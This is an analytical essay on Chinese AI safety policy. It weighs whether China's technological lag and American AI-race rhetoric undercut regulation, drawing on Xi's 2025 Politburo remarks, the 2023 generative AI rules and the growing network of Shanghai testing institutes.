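In the United States, people often cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Chinese leaders have mostly mentioned China's lag and the risks of AI together, although a country that is behind might have even less patience with safety rules.

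At the Politburo session of April 2025, Xi told the party to face up to the gap, but he also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, wrote in DigiChina's forum that the leadership had not used the word "unprecedented" for AI risks before. They also found it unusual for the readout of such a session to give safety a whole paragraph. But Xi named no particular danger, and they weren't sure that his words would speed up any rules.

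The timing of China's rules also counts against a simple trade-off. Beijing issued its main measures on generative AI in 2023, when Chinese companies were much further behind than they are now. According to the policy researcher Kristy Loke, the State Council also told regulators to tread lightly. But the lag didn't stop the government from regulating politically sensitive content, which it cared about most.

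There is some evidence that people in China also use the lag to argue against strict rules. In 2024, Premier Li Qiang promised AI researchers room for trial and error so that China could overtake its rivals, which comes close to citing the lag as a reason to avoid strict rules. Chinese developers told Alvin Graylin in July 2026 that they found the existing rules burdensome, and he concluded that most of them treat safety as a matter of compliance. But when they complained that a shortage of compute leads to less thorough testing, they were using safety to argue for chips, not against rules.

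American talk of an AI race may weaken the case for caution in China more than the country's lag in AI does. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is secondhand and comes from one person, but it is plausible, because a Chinese official who is told that Washington means to dominate will find it harder to defend a rule that slows Chinese laboratories down.

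But China's safety researchers have gained ground since then. Paul Triolo found a growing network of testing institutes at the 2026 Shanghai conference, where a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models and runs a large public testing system, is probably the most technically capable of these institutes. Triolo saw little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand a rival's model before release. Beijing won't have to choose openly between catching up and being careful until a Chinese institute can hold back a model it considers dangerous.
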